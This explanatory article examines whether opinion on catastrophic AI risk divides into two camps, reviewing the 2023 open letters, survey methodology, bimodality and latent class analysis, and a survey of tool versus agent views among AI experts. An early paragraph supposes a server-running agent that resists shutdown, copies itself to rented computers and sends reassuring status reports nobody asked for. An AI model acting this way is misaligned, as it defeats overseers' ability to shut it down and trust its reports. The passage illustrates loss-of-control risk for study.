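# The structure of public and expert attitudes toward catastrophic AI risk

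## The claim that opinion on AI risk has two sides

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the worry early in the history of computing. In the 2020s it became a subject of public argument, which journalists came to describe as a fight between two camps: "doomers", who expect disaster, and "accelerationists" or "boosters", who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Surveys can test whether opinion divides this way if the claim is specific enough for their results to contradict it.

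The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes cases where AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and cases where people deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

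Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment that shows why this is hard. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical rewards in training, so nothing had pushed the agent toward the goal its designers intended.

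Suppose a company trains an agent to keep its online service running and puts it in charge of the servers. The agent acquires a tendency to keep things running no matter what, which looks like good work until engineers try to shut the agent down. If it is skilled enough and has permission to rent computers elsewhere, it might copy itself there and send back reassuring status reports, though nobody asked it to. For this to happen, the agent needs the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

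### Where the two-camp story came from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures and an immediate backlash, some of it from researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of a well-known critique of language models, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a joint reply by Mitchell and her co-authors, called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor.

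Two months later, on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that is better remembered. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority", as with other large dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the sentence was short because people found it difficult to voice this concern, and the organizers wanted signatories to see how many others shared it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing, but most later accounts omitted this.

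Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a malicious or reckless person using AI would become dangerous well before any rogue system did, and that the industry leaders who had signed stood to gain power from the regulations they were proposing. In their view, signatories who really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should be closing their data centers. Lazar and colleagues argued that since most signatories presumably thought the danger was further off, harms already under way should come first. They did not dismiss the risk, but disagreed with the signatories about its priority. They allowed that recent progress had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely, and they wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it.

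Alex Hanna and Emily Bender went further in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They described the extinction scenarios as imaginary and accused "AI doomers" of drawing attention away from wrongful arrests, surveillance and wage theft. By contrast, Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued for discussing extinction and present harms together.

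Meanwhile, effective accelerationism had appeared as a different opponent. This online movement favored pushing ahead with AI and learning by doing. As The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains, its name is a jab at effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of the extinction-risk community came. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds describes the movement's picture of a world divided between champions of progress and forces of doom, and calls it a "recruitment pitch". So at least one source of the two-camp story was a group that benefited from telling it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, described the online debate as turning tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as the insults.

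In the spring of 2023, the people arguing with the extinction-risk researchers were mostly critics of the AI industry, who did not want to speed up AI development. A year later, the opponents in the two-sided account were AI enthusiasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) accordingly start from at least three positions: optimists, people who fear for human survival, and people who think that fear is a diversion. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), grew partly out of what she calls the "AI Twitter wars" of 2023. She describes opposing ethics and safety communities but adds that some people treat alignment as a third camp, and that researchers contest all these labels.

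News coverage in September 2026 was still divided over whether opinion on AI risk has two sides. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) presented two opposing sides in its headline. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an agency story, described "warring camps" and "a cautious middle" in the same sentence. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) rejected the two-sided picture.

### Four versions of the claim

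The claim that opinion on AI risk has two sides can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Worried against unworried experts | Most AI experts answer questions about catastrophic risk near one extreme or the other, and do so consistently | Many experts in the middle, or experts who sound worried on one question and relaxed on the next |
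| Extinction researchers against present-harm researchers | Researchers work on one problem, collaborate with their own side and think the other side's problem unimportant | Many researchers who work on both problems, or rate both as important |
| Experts against the public | On the same question, the two groups give clearly different answers and overlap little | Answers that vary more within each group than between them |
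| One political party against the other | Knowing a person's party allows a good guess at how worried they are | Similar spreads of answers in both parties |

The claim that experts fall into two camps can be tested by looking for bimodality, meaning two separate humps in the distribution of answers, and for belief constraint, the degree to which one answer predicts the same person's others. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show about science and technology. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral. The format may explain part of this split, because podcasts invite people with something to say and a guest who reached several conclusions counts several times. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since 33 of 98 conclusions about AI's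 effects on human relationships were neutral. But the sample covers only prominent speakers, and the views of the thousands of researchers who aren't invited may be quite different.

The best evidence on whether the research field has two sides is data on who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper, and then each author, by the share of matched safety and ethics keywords that were safety terms. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were within a single community, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two.

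Yet among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were "mixed", with keywords from both fields. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because any author who scores between the extremes counts as mixed, even a safety researcher with a single fairness keyword. The 83.1% figure also needs careful reading because it is higher than the separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%), which suggests that the overall calculation handles ties to mixed authors differently. The study shows a real separation in who works with whom, but not hostility or even disagreement, because co-authorship does not measure belief.

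One version of the claim sets experts against the public, yet the organizers of the 2023 statement claimed the public as an ally. Their press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. A fair comparison would put the same question to both groups, but surveys rarely do this. In Field's survey, 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a June 2026 poll of American voters in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely. A person can think a danger deserves attention and also think it unlikely, so the gap between these figures may come entirely from the wording rather than from experts being more worried than voters.

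Question wording also affects how divided the parties appear on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still large, but it mostly reflects opinions of Harris and Trump. A question about AI itself could produce a much smaller gap, or none.

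### Why the answer matters

Someone who wants to explain alignment to the public needs to know who is listening. If the audience consists of two hostile camps, half of it will hear a warning about extinction as the other side's slogan, and the choice of speaker and vocabulary may matter more than the argument. If most people are undecided or have barely thought about AI risk, tailoring the speaker and vocabulary to two camps wastes time that could go to a plain explanation, and it could even do damage. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay responding to that year's quarrels, warns that the two-sided stereotype could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Once people sort themselves into groups, fewer members have the mixed views that help them explain one side to the other.

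Jain's poll points to an audience that the two-camp picture leaves out. Only 6% of the 3,008 registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. These people already believe the risk exists, but they aren't activists. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) comes closer to addressing this kind of public. Using survey data from five countries, it identifies groups, such as "World Guardians", that are more receptive to messages about everyday harms like lost jobs and damaged mental health.

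### How a survey measures an attitude

All four versions depend on surveys, and some surveys support much stronger conclusions than others. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random so that every member of the population has a known chance of inclusion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 1,320 American adults chosen this way. Random selection makes it possible to calculate the likely error. For a simple random sample of that size, a result near 50% would fall within about 2.7 percentage points of the true figure 95 times in 100. Weighting, which adjusts the sample to match the population, usually widens that margin somewhat.

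A convenience sample consists of whoever the researcher can reach, and no such calculation applies to it. Most surveys of AI experts are closer to this type, since no complete register of them exists. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors from a large machine learning conference, along with doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and participants in an AI safety fellowship. He received 111 responses.

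The response rate was about 10%, and the people who answered may differ from those who did not. If 77% of the 111 respondents agree with a statement, but only half of the 979 others would have, the true figure for the whole list is about 53%. No one could detect this gap from the responses alone. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. His averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

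Most of these surveys ask respondents to rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Researchers then report the average or the share who agree, and both can mislead. Field's experts averaged 3.13 on that statement, close to the neutral midpoint, but a group split between the two extremes can produce the same average as a group in which everyone is close to neutral. Readers need the full distribution of answers to distinguish the two.

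A correlation measures how closely the answers to two questions move together. To calculate it, researchers multiply how far each person is above or below the average on one question by how far they are above or below it on the other. They then average these products and divide by both standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), which gives a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the answers rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship.

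Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. In Field's data, respondents who were more familiar with the term tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. Field suggests that skepticism may stem from unfamiliarity with the research. But worried people could just as easily be more inclined to read about the subject, or a handful of safety researchers, who know the term and are worried, could account for much of the pattern.

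## What would count as two camps

DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, used about twenty years of national surveys to test commentators' description of American politics as a culture war. To do this, they distinguished four properties that people tend to conflate when they call opinion divided: dispersion, bimodality, constraint and consolidation. Later political scientists added a fifth, dislike of the other side. A population can have any one of the five and little of the rest, so testing whether attitudes toward AI risk form two camps requires checking each property separately.

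### Five ways for opinion to be divided

Dispersion is how far apart people's answers are. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that AI could cause human extinction, and a fifth of them choose each answer. The variance is 2, half the maximum possible on that scale, but there are no camps, because as many people choose the middle answer as any other. If their answers are also unrelated to their other opinions and to their party, the population shows dispersion but no other sign of division.

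Answers can form two separate humps, a pattern called bimodality, without being far apart. If half the respondents choose 2 and half choose 4, the variance is only 1, less than in the flat distribution of the previous example, yet nobody is in the middle. DiMaggio and colleagues thought an empty middle mattered because people there can often mediate between the extremes. They measured bimodality with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of each person's distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. A normal distribution scores 0, and an even split between two answers scores −2, the lowest possible value. Kurtosis can mislead without a histogram beside it. The flat distribution scores −1.3 despite having no humps, and a 90–10 split between two answers scores about +5, which looks like consensus.

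The political scientist Philip Converse set out the idea of belief constraint, or how well one answer predicts another, in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). DiMaggio and colleagues show why it matters with an imaginary population in which everyone takes an extreme position on every question but chooses the side by flipping a coin. Answers to each question would cluster at the two extremes, but nobody could build a movement, since allies on one question would often be opponents on the next. Constraint can also occur without extreme positions. For example, everyone might answer close to neutral, but people slightly more worried than average about extinction might always be slightly more worried about loss of control too. Their answers would predict one another very well, although hardly anyone would disagree by much.

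DiMaggio and colleagues measured constraint with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the average correlation among answers to a set of questions. A group can have a high alpha even if its members haven't reasoned their way to a consistent position. Converse argued that beliefs mostly spread in packages, and that people learn "what goes with what" without necessarily learning why. If a podcaster argues both that AI will escape human control and that governments should pause it, a listener may accept both claims simply because the podcaster made them.

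Consolidation is the degree to which opinion lines up with social identity. Suppose the average Democrat and the average Republican are one standard deviation apart in their worry about AI, and each party's answers form a bell curve around its own average. Someone who knew only a person's party could guess which side of the midpoint that person was on with 69% accuracy. The combined distribution would still have a single hump, with most people near the middle. If party mattered for this question alone, there would be little constraint either. DiMaggio and colleagues expected conflict between groups only when the gap was large and each group agreed internally, because an advocate can't claim to speak for a divided group.

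Affective polarization is dislike of the other side. DiMaggio and colleagues did not include it among their four principles, but they measured how warmly Americans felt toward liberals and conservatives and found little sign of growing division. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, in *Affect, Not Ideology*, proposed defining polarization by social distance between groups rather than policy views. Mason (2015) described the possible result as an electorate that "may agree on many things, but nonetheless cannot get along". The AI equivalent would be safety researchers and ethics researchers who rate extinction and present harms as equally important but distrust each other because of the quarrels of 2023. The other four measures would not detect this, so a survey has to ask people how they feel about the other group.

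DiMaggio and colleagues applied their four measures and found little sign of a general culture war. Americans had grown less divided over women's roles, racial integration and crime. Abortion was the main exception. The variance on one abortion scale rose from 5.19 in 1977 to 5.96 in 1994, and answers became more bimodal and more constrained. In *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, Evans (2003) repeated the analysis with newer surveys and again found little general polarization. In *Partisans without constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2007) reported that Americans' answers had become no more variable over two or three decades, while the electorate had become more partisan.

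Baldassarri and Bearman (2007) suggest that pundits overestimate division partly because they watch political elites. The two-camp account of AI risk may overstate division for a similar reason, since it rests largely on open letters, podcasts and online arguments. It also tends to treat a gap between groups as a trend. Only repeated surveys can show polarization in the sense of groups moving apart, because a single survey measures the gap at one point in time.

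### People who answer without an opinion

All of these measures depend on the assumption that an answer reflects an opinion. Converse had reason to doubt this, based on a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50% expected by chance. He estimated that 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

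One explanation is that some people have fixed opinions and others in effect flip a coin. For 13 in 20 to match, 6 would need fixed opinions, and half of the other 14 would match by chance. Converse tested a mixture like this on a question about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electric power, which he chose because it seemed remote from most people's lives. The mixture fitted the answers almost perfectly, and he estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the subject. It fitted his other questions less well, probably because some people really had changed their minds.

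AI risk is at least as remote for many respondents. If people with no opinion answer a yes-or-no question about extinction at random, they split 50–50, and a newspaper can report that the country is divided in half. On a five-point scale, their answers add dispersion. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* shows that such answers can also add constraint. In its simulation, four unordered types of respondent answered ten meaningless questions, each type following a habit such as ticking nearly the same box throughout or scattering answers across the scale. A model with a single underlying attitude still fitted the combined data perfectly.

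Pollsters can guard against this by interviewing the same people twice, and by wording some questions so that a worried person has to disagree. A "don't know" option also helps, as long as pollsters don't count it as a moderate answer. DiMaggio and colleagues excluded such replies because they didn't think ignorance made people moderate.

Converse also warned against inferring public opinion from how much elites argue about an issue. The controversy over communists in American government was bitter and lasted years, but during the televised hearings at its climax in the 1950s, 30% of a cross-section of the public could not name any senator or congressman investigating the matter.

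### When two groups make two humps

Even where two real groups exist, a chart of their combined answers may have only one peak. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a simple proof that two equally large normal distributions with the same standard deviation produce two peaks when combined only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

The proof uses the fact that a normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward farther out. If the two means are less than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is within one standard deviation of each. Both curves bend downward there, so the combined curve has its peak at that point. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upward at the halfway point, and the combined curve has a dip there.

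Schilling and colleagues show that the distribution of human height, a standard textbook example of bimodality, has only one hump. In the American survey data they used, young men averaged 69.3 inches and young women 64.1, with standard deviations just under 3 inches. The gap of 5.2 inches is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is too small to produce two humps. Groups of unequal size need a larger gap than equal groups do, about 2.4 standard deviations for a 60–40 split and 2.7 for a 70–30 split. Even with equal groups, the dip between the humps is barely visible when the gap is just large enough to produce one, and a clear dip takes a gap of about three standard deviations.

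A second hump can also arise by chance. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 college students lined up by height, whose heights form two peaks although every student is a man. Field's survey of AI experts had 111 respondents, so a modest dip in one of its charts would be weak evidence of camps. Rounding can also create peaks. In one class where students wrote down their own heights, the men's answers had a spike at six feet that chance could not reasonably explain. Surveys that ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe may get similar spikes at round figures such as 10% and 50%.

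### The same correlations from a continuum and from two camps

Researchers often present belief structure as a chart with lines joining correlated opinions. A population with no camps can produce the same dense chart as a population with camps, so a dense chart doesn't prove that camps exist.

Suppose first that people differ only in degree in their answers to five questions about AI risk. Their general level of worry, *T*, varies from person to person and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer to each question is 0.6*T* + 0.8*e*, where *e* is random variation with the same mean and standard deviation, independent of *T* and drawn separately for each question. If worried people tend to disagree with the statement in a question, the first term is −0.6*T*. Each answer has variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Two answers have only *T* in common, so their correlation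 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or −0.36 if only one of them uses −0.6*T*.

Now suppose that half the population is worried and half is not. On each question, one camp averages 0.75 and the other −0.75. Within a camp, answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1, and a person's answers to different questions are independent. The variance of each answer across the whole population is 1 + 0.75² = 1.5625. The covariance of two answers, meaning the average product of their differences from their means, is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.36, again with a minus sign where the questions run in opposite directions.

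Nobody could distinguish the two populations by their correlations. Charts of the individual questions wouldn't help either, because the camps are only 1.5 standard deviations apart on each question, so their combined answers form a single peak.

The difference appears when researchers reverse the negatively worded questions and add up each person's five answers. On the continuum, the sum of normally distributed answers is also normal, so it has one hump. With two camps, the average sums are 3.75 and −3.75, a gap of 7.5. The variance within each camp is 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The camps are therefore 7.5 ÷ 2.24 = 3.35 standard deviations apart, well past the threshold of two, and the curve at the midpoint is only about half as high as at the peaks. Adding questions makes the camps easier to distinguish because the gap grows in proportion to the number of questions,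 while the spread within each camp grows only with the square root of that number.

| | Continuum | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two answers | ±0.36 | ±0.36 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Shape of answers to one question | One hump | One hump |
| Shape of the summed scores | One hump | Two humps, 3.35 standard deviations apart |
| Kurtosis of the summed scores | 0 | −1.09 |

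The two models would match with other numbers too. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) says it is well known that both kinds of model account for covariances in equivalent ways. It adds that a two-class model fitted to data from a continuum underestimates the covariances, so researchers with the full set of answers can sometimes detect the mismatch, but readers who see only the correlations cannot. Field's network of correlations among expert beliefs is therefore compatible with both two schools of thought and a smooth range of views.

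The summed scores can form a single hump even if there are two groups, provided the groups are close together. If the groups averaged 0.3 and −0.3 on each question, their average sums would be only about 1.3 standard deviations apart, and the combined scores would form one hump. But half of the area under each group's curve would overlap with the other's, so the groups would barely count as camps.

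### Latent class analysis

Summed scores work when the groups differ in how worried they are, but they can miss groups that worry about different things, such as people who fear extinction but not job losses and people with the opposite pattern. Latent class analysis looks for such groups directly, using people's patterns of response (Anderson, 2025, *What is Latent Class Analysis?*). It clusters people, whereas the more familiar factor analysis clusters questions, as Šimon Kucharský and Ingmar Visser explain in *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*. They found a group that was fairly skeptical of everyday superstitions but less so of other paranormal claims. A total score would have hidden this difference.

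The researcher chooses a number of classes. The model gives each class a size and a probability for every answer to every question, and it normally assumes that answers are unrelated within a class. A computer starts from a random guess, works out how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, re-estimates the classes from those probabilities and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. A bad starting guess can lead to a poor solution, so researchers run the procedure many times with different starting guesses.

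Suppose there are two equally large classes. Members of the worried class agree with each of two statements with probability 0.8, and members of the relaxed class with probability 0.3. The probability of agreeing with both is then 0.64 for a worried person and 0.09 for a relaxed one, so someone who agrees with both has a 0.64 ÷ 0.73, or 88%, chance of being in the worried class. For someone who agrees with only the first statement, the chance is 43%. The method can therefore assign people to a class even when their membership is quite uncertain.

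Researchers choose the number of classes by fitting several models and comparing them, usually with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC equals −2 ln *L* + *k* ln *N*, where *L* is the likelihood of the observed answers under the model, *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates and *N* is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. With five questions and five possible answers to each, every additional class adds 21 quantities. For 1,000 respondents, that raises the second term by about 145, so an additional class lowers the BIC only if it reduces the first term by more than that.

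With 10,000 respondents, the penalty rises only to about 193 points, while the improvement in fit from the same distinction grows roughly tenfold. In large surveys, adding classes that differ very little can therefore lower BIC, and it may still be falling at the largest model tried. In *Subgroups of non-suicidal self-injury in a large diverse sample of online help-seekers*, BIC was still falling at eight classes. The researchers chose four because they could not interpret the differences between the extra classes.

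Researchers also report entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how certain the model's class assignments are. *Lay conceptions of "being moved"* treats values above 0.8 as a sign of well-separated classes. The chosen solution in the self-injury study had an entropy of 0.74.

The main weakness of the method is that it can cut a smooth continuum into slices. Suppose people differ only in their general level of worry. Within any broad class, the more worried members will tend to give more worried answers to everything, but the model assumes that answers within a class are uncorrelated. It can reduce the correlation by splitting the class into narrower bands, producing classes with low, medium and high worry, which the researcher may give vivid names. Two people on either side of a boundary may have more in common with each other than with people at the far end of their own class.

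Some researchers deliberately divide a continuum into groups, which readers can then mistake for natural ones. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) studied a related method that uses groups to approximate continuous variation, and found that the approximation can be less accurate in small samples and other common conditions. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* warns that researchers often use the same statistics to approximate a continuum as to identify natural groups, which can lead them to extract too many classes and read meaning into false ones. According to *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators* (2020), treating five-point answers as continuous measurements also makes researchers more likely to find the wrong number of classes.

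*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) reports four classes of Americans, but that number doesn't by itself establish that four kinds of people exist. Classes whose profiles cross, with one higher on some worries and lower on others, are better evidence than classes that rank in the same order on every worry. A researcher can also fit a continuum model to the same answers and check whether the class model fits better.

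Another option is a taxometric procedure, which, according to *Latent class detection and class assignment* (2010), is used only to detect whether classes exist. It sorts respondents by one answer and measures how strongly their other answers vary together at each level. If there are two camps, the association should be strongest where the camps mix and weak at each end, where nearly everyone belongs to the same camp. A smooth continuum should produce no such peak.

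### What data would settle each version

The checklist below applies these tests to the four versions of the two-camp claim. The cutoffs for gaps between groups are judgment calls. Two equal groups with normal distributions begin to form separate humps when their means are two standard deviations apart, and they overlap by about 80% when their means are half a standard deviation apart. A gap between those values would be a real difference, but poor evidence of two camps.

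| Version | Data to collect | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried against unworried experts | Answers from several hundred experts to at least five questions on catastrophic risk, some worded in reverse | Two clear humps in the summed scores, and a two-class model that fits better than a continuum | One hump with most experts near the middle, or answers that barely predict one another |
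| Extinction researchers against present-harm researchers | Each researcher's rating of the importance of both problems, and of their feelings toward the other community | Most researchers rate one problem high and the other low. Mutual dislike without this pattern would show only affective polarization | Many researchers rate both problems high, and the two ratings are unrelated or rise together |
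| Experts against the public | The same questions, put at the same time to a defined sample of experts and a probability sample of the public | Averages at least two standard deviations apart, with about a third of the distributions overlapping or less | Averages within half a standard deviation of each other |
| One political party against the other | A probability sample, with questions that name no politician or party | Averages at least two standard deviations apart and broad agreement within each party | Averages within half a standard deviation, so that party predicts which side of the midpoint a person is on only about 60% of the time |

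## Tool and agent views among AI experts

Field makes the most specific claim that AI experts form two camps, based on his survey of 111 respondents. One camp holds the tool view, that advanced AI will remain an instrument people control, much like other software. The other holds the agent view, that it will act on drives of its own, such as a drive to keep itself running. A proper test of this claim would need several hundred respondents. But Field put the same nine statements to everyone, and his published figures show more about the middle ground than his conclusion suggests.

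### Nine statements and two clusters

Field built the survey from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 interviews with the researcher Vael Gates, who had presented them with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their views. Claude, a language model, extracted the main objections and counterarguments, and Field turned the nine most common into statements that respondents could accept or reject. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

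About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, followed by each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
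| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
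| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field then correlated the answers and charted the statements with the strongest links, joining two only if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. In one cluster, people who believed that future AIs will be tools also tended to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AIs off. In the other, people who expected self-preservation drives to emerge also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned. Opinions on when to build AGI followed the same pattern. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

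### Whether the clusters are groups of people

These clusters group beliefs rather than people. The statements are worded so that a relaxed expert would accept all three tool statements and a worried expert would accept both agent statements, so they would form two clusters even if experts differed only in how worried they were.

A correlation of 0.25 is also weak. If answers follow a bell curve, someone who is above average on one statement has a 58% chance of being above average on the other, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated.

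At least 20% of respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These beliefs are compatible, because a researcher can think that colleagues exaggerate a danger and still want them to work on it. Other respondents had worries that fit neither view. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered "that it stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society".

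Field did not publish the full distributions, but his other figures constrain them. On the statement that future AIs will be tools, 37% agreed, the average was 3.06 and the standard deviation was 1.07. If nobody had chosen the neutral answer, the standard deviation would have been at least 1.40. To match all three figures, about a fifth of respondents or more must have been neutral. The same calculation gives at least 22% neutral on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. So a good number of experts were neutral on the two statements that come closest to defining the tool and agent views. The statement about turning AIs off had the widest spread of answers, and its published figures are consistent with nobody having chosen the neutral answer.

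The safety researchers, probably only seven people, account for part of the pattern. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They averaged 1.57 on whether risks are overstated and 1.29 on whether people can always turn AIs off, compared with about 3.3 and 2.9 for the academics and industry respondents combined. That gap alone adds about 0.15 to the correlation between the two statements, so a correlation of only 0.12 among everyone else would be enough to reach the cut-off of 0.25.

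Safety researchers differed much less from the other groups on the beliefs the tool and agent views are named for. All three professional groups averaged between 3.3 and 3.8 on self-preservation drives, and safety researchers disagreed only mildly that future AIs will be tools. They differed more from the others on whether existing methods can produce AGI.

An older and larger survey suggests that beliefs about AI are somewhat correlated even in a sample without a special group of safety researchers. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed 327 people in May and June 2022 who had recently published on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Among those who thought AGI should be an important concern for the field, 74% also thought recent research had brought it significantly closer, compared with 37% of the rest. That difference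 corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.37, so many people held one belief without the other.

### Whether skeptics just haven't read the research

Field suspects that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. His abstract says that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar means. But in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 16% knew it a little, and some of the remaining 63% had heard of it without knowing more. The abstract therefore overstates the gap, though most respondents were still unfamiliar with this basic idea.

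Knowing this term correlates only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The link looks stronger in a comparison using another term, "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

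But if 23% of the sample knew the term, that is about 26 people, and 15% of them is only four. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with the statement, because an average of 1.29 means their answers add up to nine points. If all seven knew the term, then four of the other 19 people who knew it agreed, or 21%. The remaining gap is smaller, and it doesn't show whether the reading or the worry came first.

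An experiment in the same survey could have helped answer that question. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay on technological dangers by Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

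Participants' answers moved slightly toward concern after the reading, but too little to rule out chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the lack of a clear shift as support for robust and distinct worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, a large effect to expect from less than five minutes of reading.

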